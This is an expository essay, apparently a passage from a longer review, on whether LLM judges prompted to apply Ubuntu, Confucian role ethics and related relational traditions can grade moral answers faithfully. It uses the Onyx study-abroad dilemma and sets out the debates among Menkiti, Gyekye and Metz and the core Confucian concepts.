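# Can Language Models Judge Faithfully by Ubuntu, Confucian, Care and Indigenous Ethics?

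## What it means for a model to judge by an ethical framework

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and produces new text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. Developers first used these models to write, and now also use them to evaluate writing, most often by other models. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, rank or criticise a text. The prompt can also include an instruction to apply a particular ethical tradition, so the same answer might get a high grade from a utilitarian standpoint and a low grade from a Confucian one.

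It is unclear whether a grade produced this way reflects Confucianism. This doubt is most pressing for four bodies of moral thought that centre on relationships. Ubuntu is a southern African tradition in which one becomes fully a person through relationships with others. Confucian role ethics is an interpretation of Confucianism as a teaching about living one's family and social roles well. Care ethics, developed mostly by feminist philosophers, starts from dependence and the work of meeting particular people's needs. Indigenous relational thought is an umbrella term for many distinct peoples' accounts of obligations among persons, land, ancestors and other beings. Few researchers have tested model judges on any of these directly, and their tests are small. Far more evidence exists on related topics, such as what models know about cultures and how they answer surveys, but it bears on judging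 only indirectly.

### The Onyx case

In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) gave several models a dilemma about Onyx, who has a significant opportunity to study abroad but plays a crucial role in a local project that helps many people. Studying abroad promises personal growth and perhaps later benefits. Leaving would be a temporary loss for their community, whose members feel that it would slow the project and harm the common good. Tlaie asked the models how the community should balance the collective good with individual freedom and aspiration, how far Onyx should sacrifice personal opportunities, and whether a compromise can honour both individual rights and people's interconnectedness.

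Now imagine two short replies, written here for illustration, that a judge might have to grade.

*The ambition reply:* Onyx should go. A chance like this may never come again, and nobody is obliged to give up a career for their neighbours. The project is the community's responsibility, and the community can find someone else to run it.

*The sacrifice reply:* Onyx should stay. Many people depend on this project, and their needs outweigh one person's plans. A good member of a community puts the group first.

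### From prompt to score

To grade the sacrifice reply by Ubuntu, a researcher gives the judge the dilemma, the reply and a framework prompt, which is an instruction to reason or judge by a named ethical tradition. The prompt can be a single sentence. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) posed each of its dilemmas under ten framings, including ethical egoism, ethical altruism and a default with no named theory as a baseline. The researcher then adds a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking the reply. The judge writes out some reasons and ends with a score.

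The templates are short. In one from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model is told to act as an expert evaluator, reason step by step about a response to a question, and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10. In a pairwise version, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one, so it could compare the ambition reply with the sacrifice reply. In a reference-guided version, the judge also receives a reference answer. This works well for factual questions, but for Onyx somebody would first have to write the answer that Ubuntu supports, and people who know Ubuntu well might not agree on one.

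Small choices in a rubric can change what the score means. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), the judge scored answers to everyday ethical questions from 0 (no religious content) to 4 (predominantly religious in tone) and gave a brief rationale for each score. This is a sensible way to detect omission, but the scale measures only how much religion appears, so a long answer that garbled a religion's teaching could still earn a 4. A rubric for Ubuntu that rewarded every mention of community would have the same weakness.

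*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to good practice with LLM judges, borrows a scheme from measurement theory. The researcher starts from a background concept, which includes all the meanings people give to a term, then settles on one formulation, builds an indicator for it (here, the judge) and obtains scores. Anyone who writes a rubric for Ubuntu has therefore already picked one version of Ubuntu, and the guide's checklist includes a question about the criteria: "Whose values do they embed?" Researchers typically validate the judge by checking how well its scores correlate with a reference of their choosing, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this covers only one aspect of validity. If the reference is a set of ratings by people who know little about Ubuntu, a high correlation shows only that the judge's ratings resemble theirs.

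A judge's written reasons may not show how it arrived at its score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the text of rubrics alone, without the answers being evaluated, and the classifiers could still partly predict the judges' decisions. Some of this predictability may not indicate a fault, since a demanding criterion will fail most answers whoever grades them. Stronger evidence of a fault is that the judges often failed to change their decisions reliably when either the answer or the criterion was reversed. A judge could therefore write a fluent paragraph about Ubuntu and attach a score that depends little on it.

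### Where model judges work, and why their ethics matter

Model judges are most familiar from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes scoring with a rubric and an LLM judge as now standard for open-ended evaluation. If the judge misreads an ethical tradition, the benchmark will rank models by how well they match that misreading.

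Judges also supply feedback during training. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, lists this among their main applications. The judge compares candidate answers, and its preferences become a training signal. In a related method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own outputs against a set of written principles. The model being trained can pick up the judge's biases, which can begin as early as pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, the specialised scorers that many developers use to produce the training signal. The researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of data, and found that the base models' value biases carried over.

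In the third setting, monitoring, the judge's verdict can affect people directly. Platforms use models to flag hate speech and incitement, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) also describes uses or proposed uses in hiring, student grading and scientific peer review. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue, instead of reviewing each book by hand, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". A court that interprets a contested phrase has to give its reasons, and the losing side can appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model's interpretation typically lacks these safeguards and reaches far more cases.

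### Relational ethics is not the same as non-Western ethics

Relational ethics is the family of views on which relationships, and not only individuals' rights or welfare, are a basic source of moral reasons. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise overall happiness, can value Onyx's ties to the community, but only because they make people happy. A rights theorist can say that Onyx has a claim to choose freely, but that claim would hold even among strangers. On a relational view, the fact that these people are Onyx's neighbours, teachers or kin is itself a reason for action, independent of any benefits or rights. The community has such reasons towards Onyx, just as Onyx has them towards the community, so "relational" does not mean that the group comes first.

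A relational ethical framework can also be Western. Care ethics, for example, is largely Western in origin. The psychologist Carol Gilligan, whose work helped to found it, argued from inside Western psychology that Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development undervalued care and relationships. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) cites her, even though it contrasts Western psychology with Ubuntu's communal accountability and with a Confucian view on which relationships constitute the self. There are also non-Western frameworks that aren't relational, such as that of the Mohists of ancient China, rivals of the early Confucians, who argued for impartial concern for everyone and judged practices largely by the benefits they brought. A model that handles care ethics well may simply have been trained on a lot of English-language moral philosophy, so its success there would be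 weak evidence about how it handles Ubuntu.

### Surveys, thinkers and communities

Studies of culture and AI often conflate how people in a country answer surveys, what a tradition's thinkers argue, and what a community's members would accept.

Survey data are the easiest to get. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) uses regional moral views as its standard, and *EVALUESTEER* (2025) places reward models on a map built from the World Values Survey, where they lean towards secular, self-expressive values. A survey of South Africans can show how many of them approve of divorce, but not what follows from Ubuntu, because the respondents include Christians, Muslims, liberals and people who have never thought about Ubuntu as a theory. A philosopher's account of Ubuntu may be rigorous and still describe a position that few South Africans hold in that form. The people who live beside Onyx might reject both the majority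 opinion and the philosopher's conclusion after talking it over, because they know the project and Onyx.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) illustrates how easily these are confused. The study classified models' moral reasoning in several languages by ethical framework. In Hindi, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) had the highest weight, 0.38, and care ethics was also prominent. The paper calls this broadly consistent with earlier findings that South Asian societies emphasise duty and community. But a Hindi speaker's sense of duty to a parent may have little in common with deontology as philosophers define it, and the match between the label and the earlier findings doesn't show whether it does. The paper concludes more cautiously that changing the language shifts the mix of frameworks but doesn't consistently reproduce the ethical outlook of its speakers.

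What people actually do is a further question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates questions about what is morally right from predictions of what people will do. This distinction matters because even if most people in Onyx's position would leave, that would not settle whether leaving is right.

Human ratings have the same problem, because somebody has to choose the raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares model scores with scores given by graduate students and warns against treating either as objective truth on moral questions.

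### Fidelity and caricature

Fidelity is the degree to which informed adherents or scholars of a tradition would recognise a judge's reasons and verdicts as a competent application of it, allowing for disagreements among themselves. A faithful judge has to state the tradition correctly, reach verdicts that follow from it, and show where its adherents disagree.

Stating a framework correctly is probably the easiest of these for a model. Zhu and Lazar had three leading models write grading criteria for moral dilemmas, and their criteria included 84–89% of what philosophers had put in their own rubrics. The same models' open-ended answers included only 68–72%. These figures concern moral reasoning in general, but they suggest that a model can know the relevant considerations and fail to use them when it answers.

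We therefore need to check whether a model's verdicts follow from the framework it invokes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", a term from earlier work by Haas and colleagues, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. In one experiment, Tlaie altered the internal activity of a small model, Gemma-2B, to push it towards Kantian or utilitarian reasoning about a parent who had committed a crime. The justification changed as expected, but the model still recommended reporting the parent. This isn't necessarily a fault, since two theories can agree about a case, but it does mean that Kantian vocabulary is poor evidence of a Kantian verdict.

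A better check is to vary the facts of a case. The verdict should change when a detail that matters to the tradition changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests part of this by examining whether models apply a given ethical stance coherently when the prompt varies but the underlying moral tension does not. Stable verdicts alone are weak evidence of faithful judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments under five assigned frameworks, all Western. Its verdicts became more stable, but it also accepted users' framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables.

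Sometimes the competent response is to ask for more information. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats recognizing information gaps as a separate part of moral competence, alongside skills such as identifying the relevant features of a case and weighing them. The Onyx case, for example, leaves out Onyx's family, the length of the course, whether anybody else could do the work, and what Onyx and the community have promised each other.

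A judge that must return a single number can't easily show disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally work out its meaning. Their examples include chatbots that act as Islamic or Jewish religious authorities and reduce a plural tradition to one voice. They also discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who gave Anthropic's constitutional principles to a panel of judge models. In 85% of scenarios, the judges disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit. He and colleagues wanted to refine the rules until the disagreement went away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people disagree about this too, and that unanimous judges might be more worrying because they would give a false impression of consensus. They accept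 that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful. A judge can do that and still mention in its reasons that other informed readers would choose differently.

Caricature is an application that reduces a tradition to a few stock traits and ignores its internal limits, disputes and exceptions. Unlike a plain error, a caricature of Ubuntu may consist entirely of true sentences, such as that Ubuntu values community, so it can pass a loose check on correct statement. Changing the facts of the case can expose it. A judge relying on one stock trait would grade the sacrifice reply the same way whether Onyx's project was a clinic or a parade float, and would not recognize that anyone within the tradition might object.

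### What happened to the Onyx answers

Tlaie collected answers to Onyx's dilemma and several others from models current in early 2024, running the whole set five times. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models at the time, then sorted the answers into eight ethical schools. Neither model was asked to grade the answers by Ubuntu or Confucianism. The paper's discussion names seven of the schools, none of them African or Confucian: act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, prima facie duties, the theory of rights and ethical altruism.

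None of the seven labels is for Ubuntu, which is odd because Tlaie uses the Onyx case in the same paper to complain that scholars have neglected Ubuntu, and mentions Taoist and Confucian thought as further examples. Tlaie expected the models to reason mainly in Western ways, given the imbalance in their training data. That may well be right, but these labels could hardly have shown otherwise, because an answer that reasoned carefully from Ubuntu might have been classified as altruism or virtue ethics. The two classifiers agreed well above chance, but this could not have revealed the problem, since both chose from the same list.

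## Ubuntu: what a faithful judgement requires and what models produce

Adding Ubuntu to Tlaie's list of ethical schools would require defining it, and philosophers disagree about how. The word means "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as Zulu and Xhosa. People often explain it with the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, or "a person is a person through other persons". This could be a claim about how other people shape who we are or about how to become a good person. Onyx couldn't decide whether to go abroad from the first claim alone, but might be able to from the second.

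Much of the philosophy that writers on Ubuntu draw on isn't specifically about southern Africa. Kwame Gyekye wrote mainly about the Akan of Ghana, and Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, wrote about traditional African thought in general. A judge that cites an Akan proverb to support an Ubuntu verdict therefore follows common scholarly practice, but a Zulu reader might reasonably object that it has merged two cultures.

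### Can someone fail at being a person?

In a 1984 paper, Menkiti argued that in African thought the community comes before the individual, and that community, rather than rationality, will or memory, makes someone a person. On this view, nobody is born a person in the full sense. We become persons by taking part in communal life and meeting the obligations of our position, and we can fail at this. Menkiti pointed out that speakers of English and many other languages can call a small child "it", and that African societies mourn a child with much less ritual than an elder.

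In *Person and community in African thought*, Gyekye (2002) rejects both pieces of evidence. Akan uses the same pronoun for a newborn, an old man and a dog, so if the pronoun showed that babies weren't yet persons, it would show the same about the old man. How elaborate a funeral is depends on what the dead person achieved and how much respect they commanded, and some old people get very simple ones. The Akan hold back their grief for a child partly because they believe that too much grief will make the mother infertile.

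Gyekye argues that people can fail to achieve social status, but not personhood. The Akan say that a cruel or selfish man is not a person, but Gyekye takes this as a comment on the man's conduct, because people expect virtue of him precisely because he is a person. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes how Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, explained the Akan concept through a remark by Kenneth Kaunda, the former president of Zambia, who praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person" and explained that personhood is something to be achieved. So a judge that says Ubuntu treats personhood as earned is taking one side in a dispute that divides even scholars of a single people.

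Gyekye calls his position moderate communitarianism. He agrees that we are social by nature and that a community supplies the values and goals from which its members choose. But he thinks relationships only partly make us who we are. We also have reason, a capacity for virtue and a will of our own, so we can step back from our community's practices and amend or reject them. Gyekye gives duties priority over rights, and would occasionally override a right to protect the good of the community. He also insists that we have duties to ourselves, which a short summary of Ubuntu could easily leave out. He writes that the "individual person has a life to live" and must make plans for it and develop their abilities.

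It isn't clear how far apart Gyekye and Menkiti are. Gyekye classes Menkiti, along with leaders of newly independent African states such as Léopold Senghor and Kwame Nkrumah, as a radical communitarian who leaves too little room for the individual. But *A Defence of Moderate Communitarianism* calls radical communitarianism a straw man that nobody holds.

### Metz's principle

Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who moved to South Africa in 1999, developed the most systematic theory in this literature. In *A Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2022) sought a principle of right action that draws on African thought and can compete with utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. He proposes, roughly, that an act is right if and only if it respects individuals for their capacity to take part in communal relationships.

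Communal relationships combine identity and solidarity. Woodard's *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory* sets out four parts of each. Onyx identifies with the neighbours by thinking of them all as a "we", enjoying a sense of belonging, coordinating with them, and doing so for their sake or for the sake of the relationship. Onyx shows them solidarity by paying enough attention to understand them and their goals, sympathising with them, acting to improve their condition, and doing so out of compassion or altruism. Improving someone's condition includes making them better off and helping them to become a better person or to realise themselves.

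Metz wants both identity and solidarity, and either can exist without the other. A football team can have a strong sense of "we" even if the players care little about one another's lives, and an anonymous donor can help people without sharing any activity with them.

Metz also wants us to honour the capacity for such relationships rather than produce as many of them as possible. Suppose the neighbours could keep ten friendships alive by shaming Onyx into staying. That might be justified if the goal were to maximise friendship, but for Metz our basic duties are to the individuals who have the capacity. Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, adds that we normally may not treat innocent people in a very unfriendly way, even to bring about more friendliness. The theory also gives some extra weight to people with whom we already have communal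 ties.

Scholars disagree about whether this leaves enough room for freedom. Oyowe (2013) doubted that an earlier version of the theory could ground individual freedom, and noted that other theories of Ubuntu put duties to the collective before rights.

### How the readings apply to Onyx

Menkiti's account is the most favourable to the sacrifice reply, which was that Onyx should stay because many people depend on the project. Onyx's role looks like the kind of obligation through which someone becomes a person. But we can't tell from the account which of Onyx's obligations is the weightiest. If the family and elders think a gifted young person owes it to them to study, leaving would meet an obligation too.

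On Gyekye's view, the strength of Onyx's duty to stay depends heavily on what the project does. Woodard quotes his definition of the common good, which covers what every member needs for basic functioning in society and is not a sum of individual goods. If the project is the only source of clean water and would collapse without Onyx, the duty is strong. But in Tlaie's version, the loss is temporary and the members feel that the work would slow down. Onyx's duties to develop their abilities and make a life weigh against staying, and Gyekye thinks that communities benefit when individuals use their talents. Leaving for a while would probably be acceptable if Onyx first arranged for the work to go on.

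On Metz's theory, the community owes Onyx the same identity and solidarity that Onyx owes the community. The neighbours have to find out what Onyx hopes to do and help with it, for Onyx's sake. A group that treats a member as labour for its project, and takes no interest in how that member's life goes, itself fails to show solidarity, so "the group comes first" doesn't simply follow from Ubuntu.

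Onyx can't simply leave, either, because the theory gives Onyx reason to talk to the others, look for a replacement and stay involved from abroad. Metz wants his theory to explain an African moral intuition that it is wrong to settle political conflicts without seeking consensus when people still dissent. By extension, Onyx and the community should try to agree before anyone decides. If they can't agree and Onyx goes anyway, Onyx may have acted wrongly, but that wouldn't entitle anyone to stop Onyx. Metz suggests that even a hermit who refuses to share their life with others might have a right to act wrongly in this way.

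So neither reply should get a high mark under Metz's theory. The ambition reply may reach a defensible verdict, but it treats the project as somebody else's problem. The sacrifice reply mentions the community throughout but leaves out what the community should do for Onyx. Gyekye could also fault it for omitting duties to oneself. A judge that gave the sacrifice reply 9 out of 10 "by Ubuntu" would be applying something like Menkiti's view, and probably a crude version of it.

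### Cases that would expose a caricature

In *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, Calcott and Earp describe a common stereotype of African moral thought, that tradition rules and the individual disappears into the group. A friendlier stereotype is that Ubuntu just means harmony. A judge relying on either stereotype would misjudge several cases in Metz's exchanges with his critics.

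The philosopher Mary Carman argued that anger can be a fitting response to injustice, and Metz agrees. If attackers try to kill a woman because of her ethnicity, she may fight back, and a peacekeeper may shoot them if that is necessary to protect her. If the woman or the peacekeeper acts partly out of anger, that anger need not be a flaw and may even be a virtue. A judge that marked down every angry or forceful response for disturbing the peace would get this case wrong.

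Edwin Etieyibo, who works on African philosophy, raised the case of choosing between giving a farming tool to a stranger abroad who needs it to subsist and giving your own son a toy or new shoes. Etieyibo thinks the more urgent need should come first. Metz thinks the moderate needs of people close to us can sometimes come before the urgent needs of strangers, so he wants to know whether the son's old shoes have worn through. A competent judge could side with either of them but should mention their disagreement.

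Describing Ubuntu as harmony also leaves out stricter intuitions that some of these philosophers are trying to explain. According to Woodard, Metz argues against Gyekye's theory partly because it can't account for certain African intuitions, including that it is to some degree wrong to fail to greet people, to stay away from customs, or to remain single and childless. Many readers, including many in Africa, would reject the last of these. But an Ubuntu judgement about a woman who prefers to live alone is incomplete if it only praises her independence and doesn't address that intuition.

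A judge could apply Metz's theory correctly and still be unfaithful to Ubuntu, reaching a conclusion that many people who live by it would find appalling. Metz ties full moral status to the capacity to identify with others and show them solidarity. Calcott and Earp point out that on this view newborn babies have only partial moral status, and that some people with severe cognitive disabilities may lack full status too. They expect some readers to take this as a reason to reject the theory. Woodard can't see why a being's ability to act should make its interests more important than those of a being that can only be helped or harmed.

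A principle of right action might also be the wrong basis for judging by ubuntu. Futter argues in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu* that if ubuntu is a virtue, Metz's method gives a distorted account of it. Under a rubric based on virtue, a judge would consider what sort of person Onyx is becoming, and how Onyx leaves might matter as much as the decision to leave.

### Ubuntu without the ancestors

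Metz's theory leaves out much that many Africans regard as part of morality. Mofolo, in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, describes a hierarchy that rises from natural elements through animals and humans to ancestors, deities and God. Ancestors protect and advise the living. Disobeying them can bring sickness or disaster, which people may try to remedy through repentance and sacrifice. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, members of a clan may have a spiritual kinship with a particular animal. It would be immoral for someone whose totem is a goat to eat or ridicule one.

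None of this is essential to Metz's theory. His principle can guide our treatment of ancestors if they exist, but it doesn't assume that they do. Metz wanted a theory that philosophers from many traditions could accept, and he admits that he sometimes gave up what some would consider "Africanness" to get it. He also says that his project "has not involved representing indigenous African morality", which is a reason to be cautious about copying his principle into a rubric and calling the result Ubuntu.

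Metz also has a philosophical reason for leaving metaphysics out, since he thinks we can't work out how we ought to act from facts about what exists alone. Flikschuh (2025) argues in *How not to ground an African moral theory* that Metz relies on metaphysics himself, because he derives people's moral status from a property they have. If so, he can't be objecting to metaphysics as such, and we have to ask whether he is excluding only the African kind. Flikschuh suggests that philosophers should approach African accounts of what exists as openly as they approach competing Western ones.

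*African Philosophy in the eyes of the West*, by Etieyibo, makes the harshest criticism, presenting Metz's theory of Ubuntu as an example of a culturally imperialistic way of doing African philosophy. In a later article, Etieyibo objected to attempts to make African morality "less African". Metz replied in 2025 that no people has worked out everything about right and wrong. He would leave behind, for example, the view that educational and job opportunities should depend on gender, which some African philosophers appear to have approved. He adds that he has also urged the West to become less Western.

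This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a tradition is beyond criticism. It doesn't answer Flikschuh, who wasn't one of the critics Metz was addressing. We can doubt that ancestors exist and still think the belief deserves as careful a hearing as Kant's ideas about dignity. Mofolo takes a middle position. He thinks a moral theory without African metaphysics is incomplete, but he defends Metz's omission as a deliberate way of building a theory that people can justify outside Africa. On his view, the omission doesn't make ancestors or religion irrelevant to African morality.

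Anyone who sets up a model judge takes a position on this, knowingly or not. Suppose a third reply to Onyx advised the family to consult its elders and perform a rite for the ancestors before anyone decides. A rubric based on Metz's principle would have no criterion for the rite, and the judge might dismiss the rite as irrelevant. Some people in Onyx's community might think this was the only reply that reflected how serious the decision was.

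### What models have produced so far

There is little evidence about how models handle Ubuntu. In a student project at Kenyon College in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 answered five dilemmas, with and without a mention of Ubuntu in the prompt. The project scored the answers on seven dimensions of Ubuntu, including relational inclusion, dignity and reciprocity. When the prompt mentioned Ubuntu, DeepSeek scored 57 out of 70, Claude 56, and GPT and Gemini 32 each. When it didn't, the project classed all four models' reasoning as Western individualist.

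These totals are hard to interpret. The published abstract doesn't identify the scorers, who could have been students, specialists in Ubuntu or another model. It doesn't explain the scale either, though 70 points would fit a mark of 0 to 2 on each dimension in each dilemma. On that scale a single dilemma is worth 14 points, so two unusual dilemmas could in principle account for the whole 25-point gap between the best and worst models. The one-point gap between DeepSeek and Claude is too small to show that either is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a lighter, cheaper model than Google's best of that generation, so this was not a fair comparison of companies.

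A high score might also reflect vocabulary. If the scorers gave points whenever an answer mentioned relationships, the sacrifice reply could score quite well. The more interesting finding is that the gaps between models were largest in reciprocity and relational inclusion, because the sacrifice reply lacks reciprocity. That is worth testing again with many more dilemmas, repeated runs and several scorers who know the tradition. Even then, the results would only show how models answer when someone names Ubuntu. This project didn't test how models grade another model's answer.

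*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), a larger study, examined how models write about African people. It gave 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. In 96 of them, the model had to complete a story about a character with one of twelve names, which together suggested a range of racial, ethnic and gender groups. The character was either getting out of bed or collecting a school-leaving certificate and looking forward to telling the family. The other 16 prompts were questions about development. No prompt mentioned Ubuntu.

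McKenna and Tshuma, who both work at South African universities, analysed the outputs themselves. Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of cities, worry about money and draw strength from their families' sacrifices. Characters with Afrikaans names had plans and ready access to institutions. McKenna and Tshuma argue that the models define African characters through family sacrifice and communal obligation, which reflects a Western individualist view of African social life rather than Ubuntu personhood.

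The passages they quote don't support this last argument very well. In ChatGPT's story, Mthokozisi Sithole has a notebook containing a business idea, half-written poems and lists of goals, and he whispers encouragement to himself in Zulu. The story mentions his grandmother only because she taught him to straighten his sheets. Grok's story about Nompilo Tshuma centres on a text message from a former lover. Both passages describe private hopes and feelings and contain little communal sacrifice. The most community-minded character in the quotations is Jean, whose name McKenna and Tshuma chose as racially ambiguous, and who wants to run free financial workshops for township families. Even Schalk, an Afrikaner who is about to study engineering, plans a family celebration and calls to thank his teachers.

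Schalk and Mthokozisi are also hard to compare because their stories seem to answer different prompts. Schalk's timetable for his first year at university fits the prompt about the school certificate, while Mthokozisi's morning fits the one about getting out of bed. The prompts may therefore explain some of why Schalk has plans and Mthokozisi has hopes. Jacobus, another Afrikaner character, is a better match for Mthokozisi because he lies in bed imagining that he will run his own company in ten years. His story supports the claim that models give white men clearer careers. But McKenna and Tshuma offer few counts, so we can't tell how often the pattern held, and they describe their findings as suggestive, not definitive.

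They also claim that the relational subject of Ubuntu "cannot be represented" within the framework that these models encode. Their study couldn't show this, because they never prompted a model to represent it.

The questions about development may be more relevant to judging. When McKenna and Tshuma asked about the difference between the developed and underdeveloped worlds, none of the four models mentioned Ubuntu economics or African thinkers such as Samir Amin. The economist Dambisa Moyo, whose book *Dead Aid* attacks the aid system, appeared in one of the 16 answers on development. McKenna and Tshuma accept that models can write about African thinkers on request. The models seem able to produce some of this material but rarely do so unprompted, which fits the Kenyon result for prompts that didn't name Ubuntu. A judge told only to grade an answer's ethics would probably not consider Ubuntu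 either.

### Ubuntu as a slogan

In a 2011 article, Metz responded to three objections to Ubuntu that he thought were typical of educated South Africans: that it is too vague, that it leaves too little room for individual liberty, and that it doesn't suit a modern society. The first objection can also apply to writing on AI ethics. McKenna and Tshuma, for example, take from the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi the idea that relationship, community and mutual recognition constitute a person. They present this as what Ubuntu holds, without choosing between accounts like Menkiti's, Gyekye's and Metz's.

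The choice between Menkiti's and Metz's accounts matters to their argument. If Menkiti is right, people become persons by meeting their communal obligations, so a story about a dutiful character might be a thin picture of Ubuntu but not obviously a false one. On Metz's account, the story's faithfulness depends on whether anyone in it also cares about the character's own goals.

A language model learns from sentences like these. If most texts that mention Ubuntu contain the proverb and a line about community, the model will have seen that line far more often than Gyekye's pages on duties to oneself. A judge built on the model may reward an answer for resembling the line. A researcher could check this without a large benchmark by writing a fourth reply to Onyx that never uses the word "community" but has the neighbours find someone to cover the work and help Onyx to go. The judge would compare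 it with the sacrifice reply, and people who know the tradition could say whether they agree with its choice.

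## Confucian role ethics: roles, ritual and the stereotype of obedience

A language model's training data probably includes far more text about Confucianism than about Ubuntu. The *Analects*, a collection of sayings and conversations compiled by followers of Confucius (551–479 BCE), has about two thousand years of commentary, as do the books named after two later Confucians, Mencius and Xunzi. Judging by Confucianism is still difficult because these books conflict. Mencius thought human nature was good, for example, and Xunzi thought it was bad. The training data will also include many texts that use "Confucian" to mean little more than "obedient".

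### Four ideas and their work in a judgement

Confucius prized *ren*, or humaneness, above all other qualities, but he never gave it a single definition. He told one student that it meant loving others, and told another, who was talkative, that a humane person is slow to speak. Judging by *ren* involves asking whether someone acts out of real concern for the people affected, beginning with family and extending outwards.

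*Li*, or ritual propriety, covers sacrifices and funerals but also greetings, gifts and everyday manners. Confucius asked what use ritual could be to someone without ren. He accepted a silk ceremonial cap in place of the traditional linen one because it was cheaper, but he kept bowing below the steps of the hall when everyone else bowed at the top, which he thought arrogant. Mencius accepted the rule that men and women shouldn't touch hands when passing things to each other, but said that a man who let his sister-in-law drown rather than touch her hand would be a beast. So a judge applying li has to look at how people do things and can't rely only on a list of correct etiquette.

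The *rectification of names* means making people's conduct match the titles they hold. Confucius said this would be his first task if he governed the state of Wei. Elsewhere he described good government as the ruler acting as a ruler, the minister as a minister, the father as a father and the son as a son. The ruler and the father have obligations here too, so the principle doesn't just mean "know your place". A judge can use it to check whether people who claim the authority of a role are doing what the role requires.

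*Junzi* originally meant a lord's son. Confucius used it for a person of exemplary character, whatever their birth. A judge could ask what such a person would do in Onyx's position, and the answer need not be to go along with everyone else, since the *Analects* says that the junzi seeks harmony but not sameness. (It also says that a junzi is not a tool, which bears on whether people are more than their usefulness to others.)

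### A role ethics or a virtue ethics?

The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont argue that the early Confucians saw human beings as "relational persons constituted by the roles they live". On this reading, Onyx is someone's child and neighbour from the start, rather than an individual who later acquires these relationships. Stephen Angle's blog post *On Confucian Role Ethics* explains why Ames and Rosemont don't consider this another moral theory. Kantians and utilitarians rely on a principle independent of people's relationships, and Ames thinks that even Aristotle's ethics relies on a fixed idea of human nature. Ames finds no such foundation in the *Analects*, which offers Confucius's life as an example instead of giving a formula for how everyone should live.

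One story in the *Analects* supports Ames. Two students asked whether they should act at once on what they had learned. Confucius told Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first, and told Ran You to go ahead. He explained to a third student that Zilu was too eager and Ran You held back. This is a problem for designing a model judge, because a rubric is a formula, and a judge using one that rewarded "consult your family first" would mark the advice to Ran You as a mistake. Worked cases might convey role ethics more easily than criteria. But one reader of Angle's post replied that the *Analects* does contain general formulas, such as not doing to others what you don't want yourself. Angle thinks it is an open question whether that saying is a fixed principle or just good advice.

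May Sim and Jiyuan Yu have instead compared Confucius with Aristotle, whose ethics is about virtues, or settled good traits of character. Ames and Rosemont concede that role ethics is closer to virtue ethics than to Kant. They chose the label "role ethics" partly to avoid comparisons with Aristotle, which they think tend to become lists of what Confucius lacks. But Sim also criticises Aristotle for his individualism.

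On the virtue reading, a judge would ask whether leaving shows courage and a love of learning in Onyx, or vanity and impatience, while on the role reading, the judge would ask what Onyx's particular relationships call for and what would become of them if Onyx left. The two readings differ more sharply on another story from the *Analects*, in which a governor boasted of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that in his village fathers covered for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness could be found in that. A virtue ethicist has to explain why the son's silence isn't dishonest. A role ethicist can start from what a son owes his father, but has more trouble explaining what the son owes the sheep's owner.

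Role-based morality also exists outside Confucianism. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021), in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, trace it to the Stoic Epictetus and describe Christine Korsgaard's Kantian version, in which we are free to give up roles that make our duties conflict. Ames and Rosemont begin with family roles such as daughter and grandfather, which nobody chooses. A judge that advised Onyx to resign from the role causing the conflict might therefore be applying Korsgaard's version while labelling it Confucian.

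Zhu and colleagues also report the philosopher Christine Swanton's objection that a role is not necessarily good. A community can approve of a role that involves treating people badly. If a judge takes Onyx's duties from whatever the neighbours expect of a project member, it will always agree with the neighbours. The Confucian classics have a partial answer, because they make criticism one of the duties of a role.

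### Roles that require criticism

In the *Analects*, Confucius tells children to remonstrate gently with their parents, which means objecting to a wrong in order to correct it. If the parents won't listen, the child should remain respectful. Translators disagree about whether the next words mean that the child should not disobey or should not give up trying. When Zilu asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him more bluntly not to deceive the ruler, but to stand up to him.

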